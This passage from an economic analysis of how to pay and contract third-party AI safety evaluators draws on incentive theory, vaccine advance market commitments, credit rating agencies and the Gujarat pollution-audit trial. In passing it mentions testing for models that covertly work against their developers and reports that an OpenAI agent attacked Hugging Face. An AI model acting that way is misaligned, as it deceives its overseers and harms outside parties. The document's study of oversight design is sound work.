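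Fixed pay doesn't reward care, but it works in the model because the builder will do some good work without a bonus. That is plausible for researchers who turned down better-paid jobs at AI companies, but less so for a firm whose many clients compete for its best people. Fixed pay also removes the reward for speed, so the contract needs to state deadlines and the number of evaluations the buyer can order.

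Research on electronics companies, cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, fits the theory but doesn't prove it. These companies could employ their own salespeople or use independent agents, and the best predictor that a company would employ its own was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. The same reasoning favours a government employing some evaluators directly when it cannot judge the quality of outside evaluators' reports.

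Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A buyer could pay per run for standard benchmarks, whose results it can check, and pay a retainer for open-ended searches. Different teams should do the two kinds of work, because a team that does both has a reason to hurry through the searches and sell more benchmark runs.

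### Ways to enlarge supply

A multi-year purchase guarantee is a weaker form of retainer. The buyer promises to pay for a minimum number of evaluations each year, even if it orders fewer. With a minimum of 12, the evaluator in the example would break even at about $164,000 per evaluation, and its loss in a slow year would fall from $1.2 million to about $0.28 million. The buyer takes on most of the risk. In a slow year it pays for seven evaluations it doesn't need, and it may order pointless tests to use them up. The guarantee fails if the buyer can easily cancel it, as a government with a yearly budget might, or if the tests it specifies go out of date before the contract ends.

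In an advance market commitment, funders make a similar promise to any supplier that can meet a technical standard, including one that has not started work. For a new vaccine, donors promise to top up the price, and the supplier agrees to charge close to its production cost. The donors pay only for a vaccine that works, so the supplier bears the risk that development fails, while the donors risk having offered too much.

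Kremer and colleagues show that a top-up on each unit may add little capacity if there is only one supplier. Suppose a $10 million fund adds $100,000 to the price of each evaluation. An evaluator that completes 10 a year collects the whole fund in ten years. If it doubles its capacity, it collects the same money in five. At an interest rate of 10%, getting the money sooner is worth about $1.4 million today, but the second team needed to double capacity would cost $2 million a year. They propose tying the money to the capacity the supplier commits to.

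Donors tried this with a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 per dose. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million secured 15% of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010 and later increased it. By 2016, companies were distributing more than 160 million doses a year in 60 of the 73 eligible countries.

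The commitment's contribution to this success is disputed. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but acknowledge that nobody knows when it would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment. Late-stage trials were already under way when donors made the pledge. The best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries received over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. However, this is a single comparison between two different products, and Kremer and colleagues had helped design the programme. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, called for further checks of the estimates' robustness.

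Activists also objected to the price, arguing that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest a company would accept, which may be well above the cost of making a dose, and that losing a supplier does far more harm than overpaying. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 if there was at least a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though the exact figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the money. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both carried on when the price fell to $2.90.

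This argument for paying generously applies to AI evaluation if missing a danger does far more harm than overpaying an evaluator. But donors can check a vaccine against a technical standard, and no such standard exists for how carefully an evaluator worked on a report, so it would be better to pay for teams than for reports. A fund that wanted ten teams could give an evaluator a tenth of its money for each team that the evaluator kept available and that passed a skills test. Even then, a specialist, unlike a vaccine factory, can leave for a better-paid job at a developer.

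The best design for an advance market commitment also differs markedly with how far the product has been developed, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. Established tests, such as many cybersecurity exercises, are short of people to run them, so paying for capacity makes sense. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model isn't secretly working against its developers, so a fund for that would have to reward an invention that might never come. Research grants can help more there. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, reviewed the pneumococcal programme and the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, and concluded that advance commitments are promising but need other measures too.

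Paying for a second evaluator reduces a buyer's dependence on the first. In the example, a second full team would raise the yearly cost from $2.625 million to $4.625 million, or from $210,000 to $370,000 per evaluation, whether or not the buyer ever needs it. With a 10% chance each year that a sole evaluator drops out or demands an extreme price, the extra $2 million is worth paying if either event would cost the buyer at least $20 million, or 20 days of delay at $1 million a day. A smaller second team with a guaranteed share of the work would be cheaper and could grow in an emergency. The arrangement fails if both evaluators hire from the same small group of people, because the second team would then grow by taking staff from the first.

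The sponsors of the pneumococcal vaccine programme wanted several suppliers, to hold down prices and avoid interruptions. An earlier proposal by Kremer and Rachel Glennerster concentrated the money on one supplier, because sharing the reward weakens the incentive to be first. It included a price cap and possibly penalties for interruptions. The choice to support several suppliers may have helped bring in a third producer, the Serum Institute of India, at a reported price of $2 per dose, although its vaccine also received large development grants.

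A buyer that hires several evaluators may still have no second source for any one task. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows that each has a different task: Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR is studying OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests, and Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models. Together they have broader expertise than any one of them, but OpenAI couldn't quickly replace one with another.

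Joint purchasing lets several buyers share a team of evaluators and the risk that its staff sit idle. If two developers each have a slow year half the time and their orders are independent, both have a slow year together only a quarter of the time. The benefit largely disappears if rival developers release their models in the same weeks, because they then all want the team at once. A developer that stays out may also benefit from evaluators whose training the members paid for.

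A joint buyer can also negotiate lower prices. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, was paying $2.90 per dose for the pneumococcal vaccine when lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137. Some of that gap probably exists because companies are willing to charge the poorest countries less. However, a single powerful buyer can make hold-up worse, because evaluators have nobody else to sell to. A joint fund that wants more evaluators should commit to a price before evaluators hire staff, and not lower it afterwards.

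The funder bears the risk of subsidies for training and tools, because it pays whether or not they lead to more evaluations. Training subsidies suit skills that many evaluators need but none will pay to teach, because a trained employee can leave. They fail when trainees leave the field altogether. If a programme spends $100,000 per trainee and half of them go to work for developers, each trainee who becomes an evaluator costs $200,000. Subsidies for tools may save less than expected. Software that cut the added cost of an evaluation from $50,000 to $30,000 would lower the average yearly bill in the example by less than a tenth, because salaries make up most of it. The saving would be much larger if the software also allowed the same staff to do more evaluations without searching less thoroughly.

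### Contract terms when partners are few

The contract should last long enough for the evaluator to recover what it spends preparing for one developer. If learning that developer's systems costs $500,000 and the work then brings in $200,000 a year above other costs, the evaluator needs two and a half years. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first agreements are much shorter, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for a team of six from Apollo. Short pilots are a cheap way to test whether an arrangement works, but they don't justify much hiring.

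Renewal promises are often too vague to justify it either. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Citing the company's announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreement for METR's next test of OpenAI's monitoring is only preliminary. If the parties can't commit to a second term, they can at least set a date for deciding that leaves the evaluator enough time to find other work.

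Either side may need to end the contract early, and the evaluator will still have salaries to pay. For a team that costs $2 million a year, six months' notice, or payment in place of it, is worth $1 million. If the contract also lets the buyer leave at once over a false report, someone other than the developer should decide whether the report was false. Otherwise, a developer could use the accusation to get rid of a critic.

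Evaluators need fewer idle staff when they know about upcoming work in advance. An evaluator that knows a quarter ahead when models will arrive can schedule several clients with the same team, while one with ten days' notice has to keep staff on standby or rush the work. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than the earlier o1. Because release dates move, a developer could reserve a block of working days instead of a fixed date and pay extra for late changes. The testing period should begin only when the evaluator has working access to the model.

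Exclusivity protects the developer's secrets but leaves the evaluator with fewer clients. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing an unnamed source, that developers and evaluators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to restrict outside work when quality is hard to measure, since people neglect a task they can't get credit for if something else pays better. But an evaluator needs other clients to keep its staff busy, and it has a reason to tell the truth if it fears losing them. Limiting individual employees would protect secrets with less loss of business than limiting the whole organisation. A developer that insists on the broader limit should pay for the whole team, even when some of its staff are idle.

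The scope of an evaluation often has to change once testing starts. Outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. They were initially given two days on site, but were invited back twice and had six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator is most likely to need more time when it has found something worrying, which is also when the developer has most reason to refuse. The contract could let the evaluator add, say, ten days at an agreed daily rate without asking permission. Transluce's agreement has a weaker safeguard, under which Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions.

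How well a test is maintained depends partly on who owns it. A test loses value when its questions leak or when it becomes too easy for newer models, so it needs regular maintenance, which is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that owners have a reason to maintain an asset, while people using someone else's asset will neglect it if producing output earns them more. An evaluator that owns its tests will therefore tend to keep them secret and up to date, but it may spend too much time improving them, so there is more reason to pay it partly by volume. If a developer owns the tests, it can give them to a cheaper evaluator or use them to train its models to pass. A public fund could own the tests and lend them to any qualified evaluator, which would make it cheaper to add a second evaluator, but the fund would have to pay someone to maintain them.

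## Theory: payment in kind and delayed payment

Buyers can also choose when to pay an evaluator and what to pay with. Holding back part of the fee until the report has passed checks gives the evaluator something to lose even when it has few other clients. Paying in computing credits or model access often makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer that supplies them, because the developer can usually withdraw them.

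### Becker and Stigler's bond

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government should pay law enforcers so that they refuse bribes. One of the two methods they proposed was to monitor enforcers and pay them enough to make honesty attractive.

Suppose an enforcer works for two years and can take a $10,000 bribe each year, with a 10% chance of being dismissed for it. In the second year the enforcer has no later job to lose, so that year's pay has to be $100,000 more than the enforcer could earn elsewhere. A 10% chance of losing that $100,000 offsets the bribe. Leaving interest aside, the first year needs no extra pay, because an enforcer dismissed in that year also loses the $100,000 due in the second. Extra pay is therefore most effective at the end, where it deters bribe-taking in both years.

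Such pay is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging new enforcers an entrance fee, here $100,000. The fee works as a bond, which honest enforcers get back as extra pay in the second year and those dismissed for corruption lose.

Klein and Leffler's premium requires the buyer to pay well above cost. A bond puts the evaluator's own money at stake, so the buyer can pay an ordinary price. A bond also works where reputation doesn't. An evaluator that plans to close next year has no future business to lose, but it can still lose a deposit that someone else holds until the year after. A deposit also works for an evaluator that tests for a new kind of danger and has no record in that field to protect. However, whoever keeps a forfeited bond has a reason to accuse honest evaluators.

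Under Becker and Stigler's other method, enforcers join victims in claiming compensation, so they earn money from the offences they prove. An enforcer who failed to prove a case would pay the defendant's legal expenses. The equivalent for AI would be a bonus for each serious flaw that a second party confirms. This contingent fee would reward evaluators for reporting bad news. It should make them search hard for flaws that are easy to prove, such as a way past a model's safeguards, and neglect dangers that are hard to confirm. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, but a charge for rejected claims would restrain this.

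### How long to wait

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) worked out when to pay someone whose work can be judged only over time. One of their examples is credit ratings, which become easier to judge as the loan runs its course. In their model, an agent chooses once between careful work and careless work, which costs the agent less. The buyer cannot see the choice but receives evidence about it later. The agent minds waiting for money more than the buyer does, so every year of delay wastes some of the payment's value.

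Hoffmann and colleagues measure the evidence by comparing how likely a given record is after careful and after careless work. If the probabilities are p_H and p_L, the score is

1 − p_L/p_H.

Suppose checks expose 30% of careless reports within two years and never discredit a careful one. A report that has survived for two years then scores 1 − 0.7/1, or 0.3. Without checks, it would score zero, because careless reports would survive just as often as careful ones. When neither side minds risk, the best contract pays only for the record with the highest possible score at the payment date, which here is survival.

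The highest available score, I(t), never falls over time, since the buyer can always ignore later evidence. If the agent earns a rent, the buyer should choose the date t that maximises

e^(−Δr·t) × I(t),

where Δr is the gap between the agent's discount rate and the buyer's. In other words, the buyer should wait as long as the evidence improves faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of waiting grows.

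Suppose checks would expose 15% of careless reports within six months, 30% within two years and 33% within four. The evaluator values a dollar paid a year from now at 90 cents, and the buyer doesn't mind when it pays. On average, each dollar held back costs a careless evaluator 14 cents in today's money if the buyer waits six months, 24 cents if it waits two years and 22 cents if it waits four, so two years is the best of these three dates.

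Delaying payment doesn't make the evaluator more careful if no evidence about the report's accuracy arrives before the payment is due. It only makes the payment worth less to the evaluator, who would value $100,000 due in two years at $81,000. How quickly evidence arrives depends on the danger being tested for. Public users may discover within weeks that a model has a hacking skill the report missed, but it may never become clear whether a model was covertly working against its developer. Checking may also become impossible once the developer retires the model, so the contract should require the developer to keep the tested version available to checkers until the last payment is due.

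In the same model, buyers should pay evaluators sooner if they have better outside options. To hire them, the buyer has to offer a more valuable contract, and when more money is at stake, weaker evidence is enough to motivate careful work. This is relevant to AI evaluation because the field loses staff to AI companies. Better monitoring also shortens the best delay, so a buyer that pays for back-checks can pay the evaluator earlier. Some contracts need two payment dates, an early one that makes the job worth taking and a later one that depends on evidence that arrives after the first. The buyer should spread payments to a risk-averse evaluator over more dates.

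Delayed pay also weakens one argument for paying evaluators a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a bonus for speed destroys care when the buyer can never measure care. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), an earlier paper by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, studied an agent whose employer can observe one task, such as bringing in business, at once but learns about the other, diligence, only gradually. An evaluator's punctuality and care differ in the same way. A buyer can reward both if checks will eventually reveal something about care and the delayed reward for care is large enough to stop the evaluator from rushing.

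### A holdback for an evaluator with two clients

In the earlier example, an evaluator with two clients gains $0.9 million by shading its report on one of them. If the chance of exposure is 30%, deterring the evaluator takes an extra penalty of $1.2 million. A holdback due in two years has to be larger, about $1.48 million, because the evaluator values a dollar paid then at 81 cents today.

Better back-checks reduce that sum quickly, because they raise the chance of losing the other client's business as well as the holdback.

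| Chance of exposure within two years | Expected loss of business | Holdback needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.18 million | $8.89 million |
| 20% | $0.36 million | $3.33 million |
| 30% | $0.54 million | $1.48 million |
| 40% | $0.72 million | $0.56 million |
| 50% | $0.90 million | None |

These are large sums for this market. The evaluator in the earlier example charged $210,000 per evaluation to break even, so $1.48 million is about seven times its fee. Even if the buyer held back the whole fee, the chance of exposure would still have to be about 46%, compared with 50% without a holdback. A buyer that withholds a tenth or a fifth of one fee can expect very little from it unless checks are already good.

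Pooling makes the holdback more useful. Suppose each of the two clients pays $1.5 million a year, roughly what 12 or 13 evaluations shared between them would cost with the evaluator's rent included. If a fund holds back a quarter of every fee for two years, it will contain $1.5 million once the scheme is fully running. That is enough if one false report forfeits everything, including money earned from the other client. However, pooling requires both clients to use the same fund, and it gives an honest evaluator much more to lose from a mistaken finding.

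If checks discredit 5% of honest reports as well as 30% of false ones, the required holdback rises to $2.2 million. An honest evaluator would lose about $110,000 of that per report on average, more than half its fee, so it would have to charge more or find other work.

The forfeiture rule also affects what evaluators write. If they lose money only for missing a danger, they will exaggerate dangers. Checkers should therefore look for false alarms too, and judge the report by the evidence and methods available when the evaluator wrote it. A report isn't careless just because someone later finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities.

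### Who decides, and who can wait

The developer should not decide whether the evaluator gets its holdback. Suppose a developer would always pay after a favourable report, but would find a reason to refuse half the time after an unwelcome one. With a holdback of $1.48 million due in two years, reporting honestly on a dangerous model would cost the evaluator $0.6 million on average. The holdback would become a contingent fee, and the evaluator's gain from shading the report would rise from $0.9 million to $1.5 million.

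A separate panel could decide whether the evaluator forfeits the delayed payment, under rules that both sides accept before testing starts. The evaluator should receive the money automatically on the agreed date unless the panel finds a specific fault, and should have a chance to answer. Forfeited money should not go back to the developer, or the developer would have a reason to attack sound reports.

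Even a carefully designed contract doesn't settle who should order the evaluation. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* models a rating agency whose effort nobody can observe and works out the best way to pay it under different arrangements. In the model, rating errors are larger when the rated firm orders the rating than when investors do, but investors request ratings more often than is efficient. Too many requests from outside buyers could also be a problem in AI evaluation, because there are few evaluators.

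Small evaluators may be unable to wait for their money. A holdback of $1.48 million equals almost nine months of salaries for the $2 million team. If a lender charged 15% a year, borrowing that amount for two years would cost nearly $0.5 million in interest. A large consulting firm could wait more easily, but it is more likely to do other work for developers. Delayed payment can therefore exclude the evaluators whose independence the buyer values most.

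One remedy is to pay the evaluator's costs on delivery and hold back only its rent. In the example, though, two years of rent from one client is $0.4 million, which is enough only if the chance of exposure is about 42%. A foundation could lend evaluators money while they wait. But an evaluator without other assets couldn't repay the loan if it lost its holdback, so the foundation would bear most of the penalty.

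### Clawbacks, bonds and insurance

Under a clawback, the buyer pays at once and can demand the money back if checks discredit the report. In principle, the evaluator faces the same loss as with a holdback, but it can pay its staff in the meantime. This makes clawbacks attractive for small organisations. However, the money can be hard to recover, because the evaluator may have spent it by the time someone exposes a false report, and the buyer may have to sue. Clawbacks should therefore deter false reporting more among established firms with savings than among nonprofits that spend most of what they receive.

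To post a bond, the evaluator deposits its own money with a third party before it starts work. One bond can cover reports for every client, the evaluator can earn interest on it, and the buyer doesn't have to withhold any of the fee. But a new evaluator has to raise the whole sum before it earns anything, so large bonds protect incumbents. A donor could post the bond instead, but then the evaluator risks its relationship with the donor more than its own savings.

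Liability insurance can make far more money available to people harmed by a bad report, and it spreads the cost of honest mistakes over many evaluators. Because the insurer pays for the damage, insurance encourages care only if the evaluator pays part of each claim itself, or if the insurer inspects its work and charges careful evaluators less. The second option would be difficult for an insurer with only a few dozen organisations and almost no record of past claims.

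Credit rating agencies never had such insurance. An agency typically earns 0.04% or 0.05% of a corporate bond's value, or $400,000 to $500,000 on a $1 billion issue (Rhee 2014, *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry*). Default protection on the same bonds would cost much more. AI evaluators could face a similar mismatch if they became liable for everything a cleared model did.

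Unlimited liability could also drive evaluators away. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, opposed making rating agencies liable for negligence, partly because a single judgment could reach a billion dollars or more and bankrupt an agency. The agencies might also stop rating risky products. Coffee had drafted the liability provision of a Senate bill, which used a narrower test based on fraud and protected agencies that verified the main facts behind their ratings or had someone else do so. An AI evaluation contract could similarly let an evaluator keep its holdback if its records show that it ran the agreed tests properly. Evaluators would then have less to fear from honest misses, though some might do only what the rule required.

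Rhee's own proposal is to take a fixed percentage of each large rating agency's revenue and periodically give the whole sum to the agency with the best record. Three evaluators that each earned $3 million a year and gave up 10% would compete for $0.9 million. The buyer would only have to rank the evaluators, not set an absolute standard of accuracy. But ranking works best when evaluators do similar work, and it is hard to compare one that studies cyberattacks with one that studies biology. With so few competitors, the evaluators might also agree to share the prize. Rhee thinks regulators could prevent collusion and find ways to measure performance, and expects politics to be the greater obstacle for rating agencies. Performance looks harder to measure for AI evaluators than for rating agencies, because a bond either defaults or doesn't.

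### The value of a computing credit

A credit can cost a developer much less than it is worth to an evaluator. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator credits with a list price of $500,000. If the developer's computers have spare capacity, the extra use might cost the developer $150,000. If the computers are already fully used, the developer also loses sales to paying customers, so the cost could approach $500,000.

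The value of the credits to the evaluator depends on how much use it would have bought without them. If it would have bought $500,000 of use anyway, the credits are as good as cash. If it would have bought only $200,000, the credits save it that much, and the rest are worth as much as it values the extra testing or research.

This gap is the best argument for credits. When capacity is idle, a developer can give up $150,000 and save an evaluator $500,000, which the evaluator can spend on staff. A cash payment of $150,000 would support far less testing. But the gap also gives the developer influence, because credits that cost it $150,000 let it threaten the evaluator with a $500,000 loss. Anyone judging the independence of an evaluator that receives free usage, such as METR, should count the credits at their value to the evaluator.

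Credits that work only with one developer's models make an evaluator more dependent on that developer. An evaluator with six clients, each bringing a rent of $200,000 a year, just meets the earlier condition for telling the truth when the chance of exposure is 10%. If one client also gives credits that the evaluator values at $200,000 a year, that client's share of the evaluator's total gains rises from 17% to 29%, and the chance of exposure must rise to 20% to meet the condition. If all six give credits of equal value, each client's share stays at 17% and a 10% chance of exposure is still enough.

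A developer can reduce this influence by promising a fixed amount for several years and giving up the right to withdraw it. A pooled fund could reduce it further by collecting credits from all the developers and allocating them itself, so no developer knows which evaluator its credits will support. Cash from the fund would be simpler, since the evaluator could spend it with any developer or on staff.

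Access to unreleased models is harder to replace with cash because nobody else sells it. It can attract researchers who would turn down better-paid jobs, and donors who want to support work at the frontier. Suppose donors give an evaluator $3 million a year, and losing one developer's access would reduce that by a fifth. The access is then worth $600,000 a year, three times the rent from one client in the example, although it doesn't appear in the evaluator's accounts. Providing it takes some of the developer's staff time and carries some risk of leaks. An evaluator that could lose access might soften its wording, delay publication or choose research questions that the developer won't mind, even if it wouldn't publish a false report.

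### Inputs and rewards

An evaluator needs some access and computing to test a model, so these are inputs to the work. They become rewards when the evaluator can use them for something else. If a developer supplies $80,000 of computing for a test that needs $50,000, the extra $30,000 is a reward when the evaluator may use it for its own research. The evaluator would then also gain by running fewer tests, since it could keep the unused computing.

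Unused test credits should expire when the evaluation ends. The evaluator should be able to get more if it finds something that needs further testing, whether or not the developer likes the finding. A third party could inspect usage records to check whether the developer supplied enough credits and whether the evaluator used them for the test.

Even a pure input can give a developer influence, because the developer can stop the evaluation by withdrawing it halfway through. But an evaluator that refuses all free inputs has to spend scarce money on computing or run a smaller test. It may work best for the evaluator to use free credits for most of the test and buy some usage as an ordinary customer, which also lets it check whether customers get the same model that it tested.

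Publicity is easier to handle. A mention in a system card may help an evaluator win clients and donors, so a developer could offer one in return for a favorable report. A contract that requires the developer to name every outside tester prevents this trade and gives readers information they need.

### Shares and rated debt

Paying an evaluator in the developer's shares gives it a stake in what happens after its report. If the evaluator cannot sell the shares for several years, it will lose money when a hidden problem damages the company. This could make the evaluator careful about dangers that hurt shareholders, such as the theft of a valuable model. Shares could also suit a young developer that is short of cash.

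Shares are still a poor way to pay for an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator holds $1 million in shares, which rise by 10% if the developer releases its model safely and fall by 30% if the model causes an accident. The evaluator gains on average from clearing the model if the chance of an accident is below 25%. Most people would want a much lower limit, because an accident could harm many people who own no shares. Options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, would be worse because their holder gains when the price rises but can decline to buy when it falls.

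Debt is different because a lender loses money if a company fails but receives only the agreed repayments if it does extremely well. Rhee describes a 2010 proposal by Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson to pay rating agencies in the debt they rate, so that an inaccurate rating would cost them money. If an agency accepted $500,000 of bonds at face value and its generous rating hid a risk that later cut their price by a fifth, the agency would lose $100,000 without a panel having to decide whether the rating had been careless.

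Rhee calls the proposal creative but infeasible. An agency that could sell the bonds at once would avoid most of the risk. If it had to keep them, it would run short of cash. Moody's had operating expenses of $1.65 billion in 2012 and paid most of them in cash. An agency might also offset the risk with investments that gained value when its bonds lost value, unless regulators prohibited this. A stake in the debt could also tempt agencies to rate it too low. This could happen if the rating set the price at which an agency received its bonds, since a lower price would give it more of them.

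The closest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be a claim that pays out in a few years unless the model causes a kind of harm that the evaluator judged unlikely. It would work best for fairly common harms that investigators can trace to one model. It would barely affect how carefully the evaluator tests for rare disasters. If careless testing raised the chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, a $1 million claim would lose only $2,000 in expected value.

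## Experiments on paid assessors

An experiment is needed to show whether assessors respond to different terms as theory predicts. The experimenter must change the terms for some assessors but not others, and know what both groups should have reported. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. Smaller experiments have studied the effect of who hires the auditor, whether experts favour the side that pays them, and how a small gift affects someone who decides on another person's behalf.

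### An audit market that nobody trusted

A 1996 court order required Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports.

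The board, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed their payments paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices auditors must often have skipped the measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to the team's report to its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Klein and Leffler's model predicts this outcome when buyers won't pay more than the cost of poor work.

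### New terms for half the plants

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever the report concluded.
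- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

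Auditors knew about the back-checks from the start, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for failing one. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### More honest reports and less pollution

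Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter (tiny particles and droplets in the air), but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very clean results would have. The back-checks did not cluster in that range, as they would have if plants had really aimed for it.

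| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut such false readings by about 80% but did not eliminate them, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit under the reformed system. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining that system. A stricter comparison, using only readings that the colleges had repeated, gave a result in the same direction, but it was less certain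 because the sample was much smaller.

The trial's most useful finding for a buyer of AI evaluations is probably that the same organisation, with the same qualifications and certificate, reported differently when someone else chose it, paid it and checked its work. A buyer who carefully selects a reputable evaluator but lets the developer set the terms may still get a poor report.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell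 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The board's penalties explain why. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on them.

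The reform did not increase the number of reports. In the first year, 30% of plants in the reformed system and 26% of the others filed no report, some because they claimed to be exempt or had closed. Better terms for auditors don't help when a company avoids the audit, and the same is true for evaluators when an AI developer declines outside testing.

The team also tested whether more inspections by the board itself would help. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year, and citations for violations more than doubled. But according to preliminary results in the report to the funder, the most expensive penalties hardly increased, and pollution fell only about half as much as under the audit reform, a drop that could have been due to chance. In this case, paying for more inspections seems to have achieved less than changing the terms on which auditors worked.

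### What the reform cost

Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost an extra $400 per plant per year and back-checks another $180. The colleges repeated one reading in five, so repeating a full audit would have cost about $900, as much as the original. If repeating the $210,000 AI evaluation in the earlier example also cost as much as the original, repeating one in five evaluations would add $42,000 to the average cost of each.

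The journal article puts the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. The researchers call both figures tentative. They had no good estimates of the damage each pollutant does in Gujarat, so they valued the reductions at the rates China and Colombia charge polluters.

The trial is better evidence for paying auditors the full cost of careful work than for paying them a premium to keep them honest. The fixed fee was almost double the old average price, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have spent an estimated 26,000 rupees more to take them properly, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. The typical auditor may therefore have earned no more profit than before. Still, more auditors volunteered than the researchers had plants for, so some must have found the terms attractive.

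### Which part of the package worked

The researchers thought the sample was too small to test the parts separately, so every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. The trial therefore cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of doing it. These arguments fit the theory, but the trial didn't test them.

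The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell from season to season during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started at the beginning of the second year, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen at that moment in only one group, so the auditors had probably begun to report more of what they found.

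The bonus probably contributed to the jump, but nobody can say by how much, because other changes at the start of the second year could explain part of it. Auditors were shown how their first-year readings would have scored, which could have made them more careful even without a bonus. The number of firms working in the reformed system also rose from 18 to 27. And the researchers could see only that reported pollution rose, not that reports became more accurate, because the colleges hadn't yet checked any plants under the old system.

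If paying for accuracy did help, the payment didn't have to be large. Auditors in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) less per audit than those in the most accurate half. In the earlier example, an evaluator with two clients needed a holdback of about seven times its fee, because a lenient report made the client much more likely to hire it again. Random assignment removed most of that temptation in Gujarat. A modest payment for accuracy may therefore be enough if the buyer takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

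The evidence that back-checks work by themselves is weaker. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old system, the audit firms they had recently checked reported more accurately at plants of that kind, probably because the firms realised they might be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checks could do some good even if AI developers keep choosing and paying their own evaluators.

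### What Gujarat kept

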